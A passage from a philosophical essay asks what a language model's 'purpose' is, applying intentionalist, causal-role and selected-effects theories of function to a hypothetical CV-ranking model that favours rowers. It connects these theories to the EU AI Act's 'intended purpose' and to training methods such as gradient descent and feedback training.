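Suppose the researchers who trained the language model in the three-firm example wanted to test a new training method. Their company released the model to take customers from a rival, and announced it as useful for any task that involves text. The recruitment firm built its copy into a product for ranking applicants, which it sold to employers. A manager at one of these employers runs the CVs of existing staff through the product to decide whom to dismiss.

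The simple theory gives a different answer for each person or group whose intention might count.

| Whose intention counts | Recruiter's copy | Cookery site's copy | Stored copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The researchers | Testing a training method | The same | The same |
| The company, in its announcement | Any task with text | The same | The same |
| The firm that downloaded it | Ranking applicants | Translating recipes | Nothing yet |
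| The person using the product | Choosing whom to dismiss | Translating recipes | Nothing |

The company can intend a function for the stored copy without thinking about that copy in particular. Koslicki observes that a baker can intend to make a dozen cookies without a separate intention for each one. So the stored copy has the same function as the other two if the maker's intention counts, but no function if only users' intentions count.

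Under the ICE theory, neither the researchers' experiment nor the company's hope of beating its rival gives the model a function. Both explain why the model exists, but they aren't part of a plan for using it. The manager's purpose doesn't give the product a function either, as long as the manager keeps that purpose private and has no evidence that the scores identify the right people to dismiss. It might if the manager had such evidence and taught the method to other managers. The product would then have a second use, as aspirin does.

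The recruitment firm meets all three conditions if its tests show that the ranking works and it gives employers a manual on how to upload applications and read the scores. The manual is a plan for using the product, and an employer may not know that there is a language model inside. The firm's engineers also have a plan for the model, which is to send it each application with an instruction to score the applicant. Relative to that plan, this copy of the model is for scoring applicants, while an identical copy at the cookery site is for translation. These intentions concern the whole model, since nobody chose any single weight for a purpose. Whether parts of a network have functions is a separate question.

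### Is "useful for anything" a purpose?

The only plan for the stored copy is the company's. An intentionalist could say that the copy has a very general function, just as a desktop computer is for running whatever program its owner installs. Koslicki's objection to generalising Bell's intention doesn't apply here, because Bell had a specific use in mind and the company did not.

Still, a function has to set a standard. Taken literally, "useful for anything" sets a standard that no model can meet, since a model that cannot predict next week's lottery numbers would be malfunctioning. "Useful for something" is too weak, because even a program that prints random words is useful for party games. An intention that includes every possible use also fails to separate functions from side effects. If someone used the model to write a ransom note, writing ransom notes would be one of its functions.

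A narrower intention, such as that the model should respond competently to written requests, works better. By that standard, a model fails at its purpose if it prints gibberish or returns a recipe when someone asks for a ranking. But the standard doesn't settle whether favoring applicants who row is also a failure, unless the person asking specifies what makes a good applicant.

A use plan needs a goal, but the company's plan doesn't specify one. Typing a request and reading the reply are definite actions, but the user supplies the reason for them. Houkes and Vermaas noticed something similar in mobile phones and electronic organisers, which have a role "in many determinate use plans, or none clearly". The difficulty may be partly about how finely to divide plans. Houkes and Vermaas cannot say for certain whether a tea bag counts as two different artifacts because it can be dunked in a cup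 or left to draw in a pot. The same doubt applies to an AI system used to translate both recipes and contracts.

The requirement for evidence further limits what the stored copy can be said to be for. The company might have good test results for translation and for summarising documents, but it can't have them for every task. If it explains how to use the model for these two tasks, the ICE theory supports saying that the stored copy is for them, as well as for responding to requests in general. Until someone devises a plan for using it to rank applicants, ranking them is only something the stored copy can do.

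### The documented intention and the private one

Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, the provider's intention is the one that counts. The provider of the ranking product is the recruitment firm, not the company that trained the model. Using the product for dismissals, as the manager plans, is at most a foreseeable misuse.

The Act also departs from the simple theory by identifying the provider's intention from the provider's documents. This resembles the communication condition in the ICE theory, since an instruction manual is a written use plan. But the Act does not require evidence that the plan works. On this point, the European court's rule that a medical device must be capable of a medical function is closer to the ICE theory.

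There are good reasons to identify purpose from a provider's documents rather than its thoughts. Buyers can't inspect those thoughts, and they rely on the label in the way De Ridder describes. A company may also have no single intention, because its engineers, directors and sales staff can want different things from the same product. A published manual shows which of these aims the company has adopted.

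If the purpose is whatever the documents specify, it resembles the status of Searle's ten-dollar bill more than the function of his screwdriver. EU law counts a use as the intended purpose if it appears in the provider's documents, much as paper counts as money if the right office issues it. The private opinions of the officials who print the bills don't affect their value. Likewise, a provider who had forgotten a line in an old brochure could be mistaken about the intended purpose of its own system. On Thomasson's view, the inventor of a new kind of artifact cannot make a comparable mistake about what belongs to that kind.

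The ban on sexual images works differently for deployers, such as a professional photographer who uses an AI image editor. The photographer publishes no manual for the editor, so the purpose has to be the photographer's actual state of mind, which authorities must infer from evidence such as the requests the photographer typed.

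## Purpose as what a thing does inside a larger system

A mechanic can work out what a spark plug is for by taking the engine apart and seeing that the plug ignites the fuel, without knowing anyone's state of mind. The causal-role theory generalises this reasoning and holds that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gave the theory its standard form. For Cummins, functions explain how a larger system is able to do something. He thought earlier philosophers were wrong to assume that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. In one of his examples, a stone falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic, and for centuries local people use its shadow to tell the time. Telling the time is the stone's function, but it doesn't explain the stone's presence, because nobody put the stone there.

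### Cummins's definition

A part *x* has the function of doing F in a system *s*, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do G, if and only if:

- *x* is able to do F in *s*, and
- A appropriately and adequately explains how *s* can do G, partly by citing *x*'s ability to do F there.

An analysis, in this sense, breaks a complicated capacity into simpler ones and shows how they combine, in a way someone could draw as a flow chart. Many explanations don't work like this. A physicist explains why a cork rises in water by comparing the densities of cork and water and applying a general law, without dividing the cork into parts that do different jobs.

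An electric kettle that switches itself off is a better subject for analysis. The capacity to be explained is its ability to boil water and then stop heating it. A heating element turns electric current into heat. Once the water boils, steam passes down a tube to a strip of two metals, which bends because they expand by different amounts, and this opens the switch. Opening the switch is the strip's function because the strip can do it and the explanation relies on that ability.

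The strip also clicks as it bends. The kettle would switch off just as well without the click, so the click is a side effect in an explanation of how the kettle switches off. But a blind cook might listen for the click to know when to pour. In an explanation of how the cook makes tea, clicking is one of the strip's functions. Cummins takes the same view of the heart's sound. Calling the heart a noise-maker seems wrong because people don't usually explain anything by its noise, but it would seem natural in an explanation of how a steady thump affects someone's mind.

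So under this definition, a part has a function only after somebody specifies the system that contains it and which of that system's capacities they want to explain. Likewise, the kettle as a whole has a function only as part of something larger, such as a kitchen where people make tea.

Once somebody has made those two choices, it doesn't matter who designed the kettle or why. Cummins deliberately leaves out designers' intentions, because brains have no designer and archaeologists dig up devices whose designers' aims nobody knows. A thing's real function may also differ from the intended one, which he thinks is especially likely for social institutions and complex computers.

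### A language model in a hiring workflow

Software can have causal-role functions too. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter inside an email system.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job and uses the recruitment firm's product to choose ten people to interview. One program extracts the text of each application. Another sends the text to the language model, with an instruction to score the applicant from 0 to 100 and give a one-sentence reason. A third program sorts the applicants by score, and a manager invites the top ten.

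Any explanation of how the employer narrows 400 applications to ten has to mention that the model can score them, so scoring applications is the model's function in this workflow. The recruitment firm would agree, but the function doesn't depend on its agreement. It would be the same if the firm had lost all its documents, or if an employee had connected the model to the inbox without telling anyone.

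The model has other functions relative to other things that an investigator might want to explain about the same employer.

| What the investigator wants to explain | What the model contributes |
| --- | --- |
| How the employer reduces 400 applications to ten | It scores each application |
| How the employer answers complaints from rejected applicants | It writes a reason for each score |
| How managers avoid the discomfort of rejecting people | It supplies a score for them to point to |
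| How the employer comes to hire so many rowers | It gives rowers higher scores |

Sparing managers discomfort was a latent function, which an intentionalist had to call a side effect. The causal-role theory counts it as a function, because a contribution can be real without anyone intending or even noticing it. But the theory also counts the model's preference for rowers as a function, and most people would call that preference a fault.

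### Does the theory count too many effects as functions?

Critics think Cummins's definition counts too many things as functions. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, reports an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Rain helps crops grow, so the definition seems to give rain clouds the function of watering crops. Artiga objects that any contribution to a larger system's capacity might qualify as a function, which would leave the theory unable to separate functions from side effects.

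Cummins partly answers this by saying that an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that the parts are organised in a complex way. He imagines someone explaining the noise of the circulatory system by saying that each organ adds its own sound and the heart supplies the throb. Even if this is true, it explains a noise by smaller noises, so talk of functions adds little. Cummins admits that there is no sharp line between interesting and uninteresting analyses.

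Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, gives a more precise account of organisation. He limits the theory to mechanisms, whose parts act on one another to produce some result. To distinguish mechanisms from mere heaps, he borrows four tests from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A property of a whole is just the sum of its parts' properties if:

- swapping the parts around makes no difference to it;
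- adding or removing parts changes only its amount;
- it survives when someone takes the whole apart and puts it back together;
- the parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

The volume of a glass of gin passes all four tests. The circulation of blood fails them, since a kidney can't replace a heart and surgeons can't rearrange the organs freely. The heart therefore has a role in circulation, whereas a spoonful of gin has no such role in the volume of the glass.

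This restriction rules out some silly functions. The stored copy of the language model helps fill a disk, but any file of the same size would do this equally well, so it has no mechanistic role there. The preference for rowers still counts as a function, because the programs and the manager work together, and changing how the model scores rowers would change who gets an interview. Craver accepts results like this. He says the containing system can be destructive, and that heart disease has mechanisms just as circulation does.

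In a later chapter in Huneman's collection *Functions* (2013), Craver argues that functions depend on the investigator's interests. On his view, the world contains causes and effects but no purposes. People pick out a behaviour they want to understand, and the parts get their functions from their roles in producing it. For example, one receptor in the brain has a role in the mechanisms of spatial memory and probably another in the mechanisms of drug addiction.

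An investigator still can't invent functions at will, because whether the system behaves in the chosen way and whether a given part affects that behaviour are questions of fact. If rowers had no better chance of an interview than anyone else, favouring them could not be the model's function in any explanation of whom the employer hires.

The reply works well for biologists, who can give a receptor a different role for each thing they want to explain. It is less useful to a regulator who needs to know which of a product's many effects is its purpose. An investigator who starts by asking how the employer chooses people to interview has already decided that hiring is what matters, and no fact about the model required that decision.

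Cummins's theory of function may be incomplete even in biology. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that explanations of how bodies and brains work use two notions of function, a minimal one and one of normal, proper function. She thinks Cummins's original definition matches neither.

### Can a part fail at its function?

Under Cummins's definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it. If the strip in the kettle snaps, it can no longer open the switch, so opening the switch is no longer its function. The strip is therefore not failing to do anything it is supposed to do. The nazar also does not have the function of protecting people from the evil eye under this definition, because it never could.

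Some defenders of the theory accept this. As Conley reports, the philosopher Christopher Boorse says that a can opener that can't open cans may have opening them as its typical or intended function, but not as its function without qualification. Another philosopher, Davies, thinks that talk of malfunction just projects people's wishes and expectations onto things. Cummins allows that people may properly say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't, if they mean what its designer intended.

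Conley thinks these concessions are unnecessary, because whether something can do a task depends on the conditions. An engineer might say that a rocket with an empty tank can launch, since somebody only has to fill the tank and press a button. But if a villain is running towards the button, it is equally true that it can't launch. Similarly, a failing heart can pump efficiently with medication or surgery, so it meets Cummins's condition. It is dysfunctional because it can't do so in normal conditions.

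This lets the theory describe the snapped strip as a broken part of the kettle. But somebody still has to say which conditions are normal. Conley leaves this open and mentions statistics, evolutionary history, designers' intentions and human attitudes as candidates. For a kettle, the most natural choice may be its designers' intentions, which Cummins had hoped to do without.

Suppose the hiring model's scores are no better than chance. In an explanation of how the employer reduces 400 applications to ten, the model still works, because random numbers also produce a top ten. In an explanation of how the employer finds good staff, it has no function, because it doesn't help. Most people would instead say the product is for finding good applicants and is bad at it. Conley's version could allow this on the grounds that the model would find good applicants after more training. But the cookery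 site's copy might do so too, and nobody would call that a broken recruitment tool. Conley acknowledges that such a flexible account could make almost anything count as dysfunctional.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British management theorist Stafford Beer went further than Cummins when he coined the popular slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID. It applies to whole systems, such as hospitals and governments, and doesn't require choosing a capacity to explain. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, defends it as an aid to understanding institutions. He recommends starting by assuming that an institution's results are exactly what it was designed to produce, so that "the machine is never broken".

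Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in a 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A cancer hospital tries to cure as many patients as possible, he points out, but if the slogan were true, its purpose would be to cure two-thirds of them. New York's buses exist to carry people and pollute as a side effect, but the slogan would make emitting four billion pounds of carbon dioxide their purpose.

Alexander's two examples resemble the two main objections to Cummins, but they count less against his causal-role theory. On that theory, emitting carbon dioxide is a function of the buses only relative to an explanation of something like the city's effect on the climate, so someone who accepts the theory need not call it *the* purpose of the buses.

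According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, readers' most popular defence of the slogan was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at a hidden purpose that matters more. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering, but objects that the slogan makes it sound like the only possible explanation.

Another reader on Astral Codex Ten argued that side effects are part of a system's purpose if the system took them into account and still judged the overall result worthwhile. A reply objected that this is not a fair use of the word. That seems right, since a surgeon who accepts that an operation will leave a scar doesn't operate in order to leave one. Another comment there suggested that a system always has more than one purpose, and that these often conflict.

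The popular defence is more convincing as advice about evidence than as an account of what purpose is. Suppose the employer learns that the model favours rowers, could correct this in an afternoon, and leaves it alone for five years. We could reasonably suspect that somebody likes the result. But that suspicion rests on people having kept the model unchanged, and the idea that a thing's purpose is whatever people keep it for is part of the etiological theory.

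### What an inspector could find

Of the three main theories, the causal-role theory comes closest to making purpose discoverable by inspection. Once someone has chosen a system and a capacity to explain, they can identify what each part contributes by testing causes and effects. Craver's chapter in Huneman's collection describes how neuroscientists decide whether a chemical is a neurotransmitter, meaning that it carries signals between nerve cells. Textbooks list six criteria, none of which concerns how the chemical evolved. One is that the sending cell must release enough of the chemical to affect the receiving cell, and another is that drugs that block the chemical's action should prevent the effect.

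An inspector could study the hiring workflow similarly. Replacing the model's scores with random numbers would show whether the scores affect who gets an interview. Submitting pairs of applications that differ only in whether they mention rowing would reveal the preference for rowers. The inspector could also trace where each score goes. The results would not depend on what the firm wrote in its brochure.

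But the inspector needs access to the workflow as well as the model. Craver observes that people can describe a heart as contracting, expelling blood, pumping blood around the body or distributing oxygen. A heart can contract by itself, but the other descriptions depend on more and more of its surroundings. Similarly, people can describe the recruiter's model as continuing a piece of text, returning a number, scoring an applicant or helping to decide who gets an interview.

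An inspector with only the weights and a computer to run them on could learn that the model continues text, returns a number when asked for a score, and favours rowers. But the weights don't show whether anyone sends the model real applications or uses the scores. Researchers can use Cummins's method to look for the functions of parts inside the network, but that would not show what the whole model is for.

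A mechanic who finds a spark plug on a bench can guess where it belongs, because spark plugs fit few kinds of machine. A general-purpose model fits many systems and can have a different function in each. The same model can score applicants for a recruiter and translate recipes for a cooking site, and nothing in the theory makes either one its real function. Cummins says something similar about an assembly line that makes several products, where a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product but be the worker's function in making another.

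The model continues text whether it is used for hiring or for recipes, so calling that its single function can't help decide whether a use belongs on the AI Act's high-risk list. A law could, however, classify models by their abilities instead. The stored copy has the same abilities, but on this theory it has no function because nothing larger uses them. If its owner connects it to a housing office's inbox to sort repair requests, it will acquire a function without any change to its weights.

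## Purpose as what a thing was selected for

Etiological theories define a thing's function as the effect for which people or nature selected or kept it, or its ancestors. A kettle is for boiling water because people have gone on making and buying kettles for that reason. A broken kettle is still for boiling water, because breaking it doesn't change this history. If an employer leaves a biased hiring model alone for five years, somebody may be keeping it for its bias, and in that case these theories would count the bias as part of its function.

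### Wright's formula

The philosopher Larry Wright set out the modern version in a 1973 article called "Functions". Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, describes much of the next 20 years' work on the subject as refinement of Wright's idea. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two things are true:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z results from X's being there.

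A laptop fan's cooling satisfies both lines. Its whirring satisfies only the second, because the whirring results from the fan being there but isn't the reason it's there. The first line isn't enough by itself either. Oxygen is in the blood because it binds to haemoglobin, but the binding is how the oxygen gets there, not a result of its presence.

The formula applies to both hearts and fans, because natural selection and engineers' choices both make a thing's effects part of the reason it is there. It gives no function to Cummins's stone in the mosaic, at least until somebody decides to leave the stone there for the shadow it casts.

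However, a thing can also stay in place because of its effects without being for anything. In an example from Christopher Boorse, a scientist builds a laser with a rubber hose that carries chlorine gas. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend it. The leak remains because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, but nobody would say that the leak is for releasing gas. Similarly, if a bug stops a program from sending error reports, its developers may never fix it because no reports arrive.

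The formula also has trouble with things that don't work. Taken literally, "it does Z" is false of a fan that has seized up, and no nazar has ever hung in a house because it keeps off the evil eye, since none does. Wright could say that the broken fan is there because other fans cool laptops. But then its function depends on the history of fans as well as on what this one does.

### Selected effects

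Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, builds that history into the definition. She uses the term "proper function" for what a thing is for. Roughly, an item has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

- The item is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy. The earlier items did F partly because of the properties that the copying preserved, and the item exists because they did F.
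- The item is the product of an earlier device whose own proper function is to do F, and which normally does F by producing items like this one.

A heart meets the first condition because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and pass on the genes for hearts. The leak in the hose meets neither condition, because it isn't a copy of earlier leaks and no device produced it to release gas.

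Millikan says items meeting the second condition have "derived" proper functions. Suppose a locksmith's machine is for opening customers' locks, which it does by making keys. A newly cut key is then for opening a particular lock, even if no earlier key fitted that lock. If the machine slips and cuts a useless key, that key is still for opening the lock, even though it can't.

Her main complaint is that theories like Cummins's deal badly with such failures. A mating display that attracts no mate still has its purpose, because the purpose comes from the past.

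Neander developed a similar theory for organisms in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). In her full definition, which Buller quotes, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

Critics object that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is not trying to describe what people have in mind when they talk about functions. Her definition is meant to be like the discovery that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, which people who talk about water need not know. Neander rejects this defence and thinks conceptual analysis still has an important role in the philosophy of science.

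Millikan also accepts that if a freak collision of molecules produced an exact double of a living person, the thing in the double's chest would not be for pumping blood, because it would have no history. She compares it to fool's gold. In the real world, she argues, nothing nearly so complex arises without the right history, so a thing's present structure is a reliable sign that it has a function. But the structure is not what gives it that function, just as turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign of acidity but not what makes something an acid.

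### From copying to keeping

People keep many things without copying them, and the same happens in nature. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that such things can also acquire functions. His main example is the synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell affects another. When two synapses compete for the same target, the more active one may survive and the other disappear. The survivor has outlasted its rival without reproducing.

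Experiments on kittens in the 1960s showed this kind of competition. If one eye was covered for the first few months of a kitten's life, most cells in its visual cortex responded only to the other eye, even after the cover came off. Disuse alone couldn't explain the change, because kittens with both eyes covered still had cells that responded to both. The researchers inferred that connections from the open eye had displaced those from the covered eye.

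Garson therefore defines a trait's function as the activity that caused it to reproduce more than its rivals, or to last longer than they did, within a population. He argues that anyone who accepts the older theory should accept this one. Philosophers like the older theory because a history of selection separates functions from accidents, explains why a trait exists and makes malfunction possible. The history of a surviving synapse does all of this too, so the older theory's requirement that traits be copied seems arbitrary.

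Garson doesn't think every useful change in the brain creates a function. Under Hebb's rule, a nerve cell that often activates another becomes more strongly connected to it, even if no other connection is competing. He holds that this process alone creates no new functions, because nothing has been selected over anything else. At most, it amplifies functions the cells already have.

Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, so Garson's definition seems at first to give their hardness a function, though it has none. Garson first replied that the rocks don't form a population, because one rock's erosion has no effect on another's. Critics then imagined rocks grinding one another down in a pile, a landslide or a rock tumbler. In a 2024 paper, Garson adds that members of a population must affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. This condition includes two mice running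 for the same food pellet and excludes two rocks in a tumbler.

Conley draws a different conclusion from the rocks and would keep the requirement of copying. He argues that synapses can still have derived functions because the brain mechanism that sorts them has a function of its own. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, also defends Millikan's derived functions against the charge that her theory can't deal with new traits. Garson finds the appeal to derived functions unnecessarily roundabout, and adds that requiring copying also produces odd cases, such as an imaginary machine that happens to clone smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones.

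### New inventions and things that never worked

Garson intends his theory for living things and doesn't consider it a failure if the theory doesn't cover artifacts. Some artifacts do fit it quite well. Artiga mentions the stone points that hunters fixed to their weapons. Hunters probably copied these points because the points killed animals, and researchers have used the tools of evolutionary theory to model how the designs changed.

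Sundback's first zipper is harder for etiological theories to explain, because it had no ancestors. In 2003 Vermaas and Houkes used cases like this to challenge those theories. They wanted a theory of function to allow for malfunction, require some physical support for a function, give plausible functions to new inventions, and distinguish an artifact's lasting, proper functions from passing, accidental ones.

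They argued that a theory based on copying, without anyone's intentions, can't account for new inventions. In their view, only a theory based on intentions instead of copying could meet all four requirements, and they offered an early version of what became the ICE theory.

Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replied that their theory and others of its kind fail to separate proper functions from accidental ones. A person can intend to open a paint can with a screwdriver just as definitely as to turn a screw with it. Preston suspects that no theory can meet all four requirements. She would give up the one about new inventions to preserve the social side of artifact function, which is so prominent in everyday experience. The drawback is that Sundback's first zipper then had no proper function.

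Millikan's derived functions offer a way to avoid that drawback. She holds that an intention also has a proper function, which is to bring about what the person intends. Sundback's intention to join two edges of cloth therefore had the function of getting them joined, and the zipper he made to carry it out inherited that function.

Another solution is to widen the meaning of selection. Early in the twentieth century, the French philosopher Edmond Goblot counted intelligent design as a kind of selection, as Garson (2020) describes in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*. On this view, Sundback selected the zipper when he chose its design. But both solutions bring back designers' intentions and the question of whose intentions count.

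Things that have never worked are even harder to account for. Philosophers call their functions phantom functions. *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* gives the example of feng shui mirrors, whose function is to deflect qi energy, although none can. The paper defends the evolutionary theory against Preston, who thought such cases refuted it. Preston later proposed a criterion that allows phantom functions to be proper functions. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, objects that this criterion can't explain why the mirrors exist or set a standard for them to meet.

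However, an etiological theory needs an effect that earlier mirrors actually had. People may have kept buying mirrors because the mirrors made them feel safe, or because their parents had one. If feeling safe explains the sales, the theory implies that the mirrors are for reassurance. That might be a sensible latent function, but it isn't what their owners would say the mirrors are for.

If a CV ranker does no better than chance but keeps selling because it spares managers the discomfort of rejecting people, then on this theory its function is to spare them that discomfort, not to find good applicants.

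### Combined theories

Preston responds to these difficulties by accepting two kinds of function. Some functions come from a history of copying, and others, as in Cummins's theory, come from what a thing now contributes to a larger system. An iron that props a door open is for pressing clothes in the historical sense and for holding the door open in Cummins's sense. A working prototype of the zipper has a function in Cummins's sense as soon as somebody sews it into a boot.

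Artiga objects that neither kind of function covers the nazar. Artiga also objects that a hammer has the same function under both kinds, because driving nails is both why people have copied hammers and what a particular hammer contributes to building a shed.

His own theory joins history to intention instead. An effect F is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if and only if:

- The artifact belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because things of that type did F.
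- Somebody with control over the artifact designs, produces or intends to use it to do F.

Driving nails is a paradigm function of hammers because people intend hammers to do it, and because their doing it helps explain why people went on making them. A function that meets only one of these conditions is marginal. Protecting people from the evil eye is a marginal function of the nazar, since people intend it but no nazar has ever done it. Strengthening a group's identity is a marginal function of the totem pole, since nobody intends it but it helps explain why people went on making totem poles.

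Artiga thinks marginal functions also explain less. Someone who knows what an umbrella is for can work out a good deal about its shape, but knowing what an amulet is for tells them almost nothing. The nazar seems to be a partial exception, since its eye shape surely has something to do with the evil eye.

For Artiga, an artifact's function depends much more on copying than on competition. He argues that an umbrella would be for keeping off rain even if it were the only model that had ever existed. Under Garson's definition, which requires rivals in a population, that umbrella would have no function.

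The original designer's intention doesn't settle a thing's function either. Spencer Silver was trying to make a super-strong adhesive when he invented the weak one used in Post-it notes. The notes' present function comes from what users wanted and from the effects that led people to make more of them. But when people intend a thing to do one job and reproduce it because it does another, as can easily happen with a language model, Artiga's theory gives it two marginal functions and no rule for choosing between them.

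### Four processes that might select a model

Developers first train a language model by gradient descent. The training program gives the network some text and asks it for the probability of each possible next word (or piece of a word). Suppose the text is "the kettle boils the" and the next word is "water", to which the network gives a probability of 0.2. The program measures the error as minus the natural logarithm of this probability, which is about 1.61. It then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

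new weight = old weight − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. If the network then gives "water" a probability of 0.25, the error falls to about 1.39. The program repeats this over a vast amount of text.

Developers usually continue with feedback training. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people, or another model trained to imitate their judgments, rate them. The program then adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. For a programming task, an automatic test of the code can replace the rater.

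During training, developers save copies of the network at intervals, and they may train several networks with different settings. They test the results and release the version that does best. If it sells well, they run it on more machines and other firms build it into products. If it sells badly, they withdraw it.

| Process | What the model would be for | What would count as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
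| Gradient descent on text | Predicting text | Giving a low probability to the words that actually come next |
| Feedback training | Earning high ratings | Writing a correct answer that raters dislike |
| Choice among saved versions | Doing well on the developer's tests | Scoring worse than an earlier version |
| Commercial copying | Selling | Losing customers to a rival |

Some of these functions sound too cynical. Raters mostly prefer helpful answers, so perhaps feedback training gives the model the purpose of helping people. But training changes the weights according to the ratings, so if raters also like confident mistakes, it will reinforce those too.

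"Selling" is easier to replace with a more specific function. Every organ helps an animal leave offspring, but people say the heart is for pumping blood because that is its specific contribution. Likewise, a model's specific contribution to its sales may be drafting letters or summarising reports. If it sells for many such reasons, it has many functions of this kind.

### Is gradient descent selection?

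There is a good case that gradient descent gives a model a function, whether or not it counts as selection. The weights have their present values because those values predict text well, so Wright's formula fits. This history explains why the network is the way it is, separates predicting text from side effects such as heating the computer, and sets a standard that a damaged network would fail to meet. Garson gives the same reasons for counting the survival of a synapse as a source of function.

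But gradient descent needs only one network. It calculates which way to move the weights and moves them, rather than trying out thousands of slightly different networks and keeping the best one. Nobody built the networks with nearby weight settings, so they can't have competed for anything, even if one calls them a population. On Garson's definition, gradient descent alone therefore looks more like Hebb's rule than like the competition in the kitten's brain.

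Some philosophers, with whom Garson disagrees, think that feedback can create functions without selection, as long as a thing's past effects help to keep it in existence. They could accept gradient descent as a source of functions without having to show that it is a form of selection. Millikan could reach the same result through derived functions. Developers have copied and reused training programs because these programs produce networks that predict text. If this gives the program the function of getting text predicted, the network inherits that function, as a new key does from the locksmith's machine. Most accounts that give the network any function at this stage therefore give it the same one, predicting text.

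Feedback training is closer to ordinary selection because the model produces rival answers. Garson counts trial-and-error learning as selection, and gives the example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter one. The model's possible answers to a request also compete in a sense, because their probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. But it is doubtful whether probability is a resource in the way food is.

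A function may also belong to a behavior and not to the whole system that produces it. In Garson's example, an infant's piercing cry acquires the function of attracting the father, but the infant doesn't. Feedback training likewise selects ways of answering within one network, so it could give a polite refusal the function of earning a high rating without giving the whole model that function.

The choice among saved versions is a clearer case of selection, because developers compare whole networks and keep one. The networks compete for release, much as synapses compete for a target. If developers train one network and release it without comparing it to any other, this kind of selection does not occur.

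Commercial copying fits even the traditional theory, since it produces new copies because of what earlier copies did. It also meets Artiga's first condition, even without rivals. But it can't explain the function of the first copy, which had to exist before anyone could buy it.

### When training history and present use conflict

These processes may have nothing to do with hiring. The recruiter's copy may come from a network that learned to predict web pages, was rated highly by its raters and sold well to people who wanted help with letters. When the firm first connects it to job applications, it has not been selected for ranking applicants. It can acquire that function later if employers renew their subscriptions because the ranking works for them.

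This delay is a serious problem for a law that has to classify a product before anyone uses it. A defender of the theory could reply that the product has a derived function from the start, because the recruitment firm built it to rank applicants. But then the firm's intention determines the classification, and the selection history adds nothing.

The stored copy had no function on the causal-role theory, but on an etiological theory it inherits whatever functions its ancestors acquired in training and on the market, just as an iron that has never left its box is for pressing clothes. The cookery site's copy inherits the same functions, and may later acquire another if the site keeps the copy because it translates recipes well.

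A new function can conflict with an inherited one. Suppose the model learned from writing about careers that people who row tend to get good jobs. When the recruiter's program prompts it for a score, the model may give rowers a high one because such a text would probably continue that way. It would then succeed at its inherited function, predicting text, but fail at its new one, finding the best applicants.

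Garson accepts conflicts like this in biology. The brain's reward system may have evolved to make animals pursue food and sex, and then acquired, through learning, the function of making them pursue cocaine at the expense of both. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg regards this as an objection to his theory. Garson replies that it is an interesting consequence, and that the traditional theory has the same consequence, because selection can favour a trait in individuals while working against it in groups.

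A biologist can accept two conflicting functions, but a regulator deciding whether a product is faulty needs to know which one takes priority. One option is to count only recent selection, as some selected-effects theorists do. Employers' reasons for keeping the product over the past year would then outweigh anything that happened in training. This would also explain how aspirin's main function could change without any change to the tablet.

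Even recent selection can give a model a purpose that nobody wanted or knew about. Suppose the recruitment firm tried three models before launch and chose the one whose rankings best matched its clients' past decisions. If past managers favoured rowers, favouring rowers helped this model get chosen. It would then be one of the model's purposes, whereas an intentionalist would call it a defect.

The five years during which an employer left the model alone are less conclusive. If managers looked at the results and chose not to replace the model because they liked hiring rowers, they kept it for its bias. If nobody checked, the bias played no part in keeping the model and is only a side effect. The model would rank applicants the same way in both cases, so an inspector would need to know why the employer kept it to tell them apart.

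## Whether the parts of a trained network have functions

An engineer put the metal strip in a kettle because steam would bend it and open the switch. A language model also has parts that do particular jobs, but they form during training without an engineer putting them there. Researchers sometimes discover afterwards what a group of weights does. Even if the whole model has a purpose, it is unclear whether such a part has one.

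A few parts do have an intended job. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes one of them, self-attention, which lets a network use earlier words in a text when it processes a later one. In "The cat sat on the", it can connect "sat" with "cat". Engineers include it for this reason, so an intentionalist can easily say what it is for. But training determines which earlier words each layer picks out and what the layer does with them.

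### A step from countries to capitals

When a network processes a text, each layer turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The activations change from one text to another, but the weights stay the same.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on language models' activations. They gave language models a prompt that asked for the capital of France, supplied the answer "Paris", and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network added a particular list of numbers to its activations. The model then answered "Warsaw", but would have answered "Poland" without the addition.

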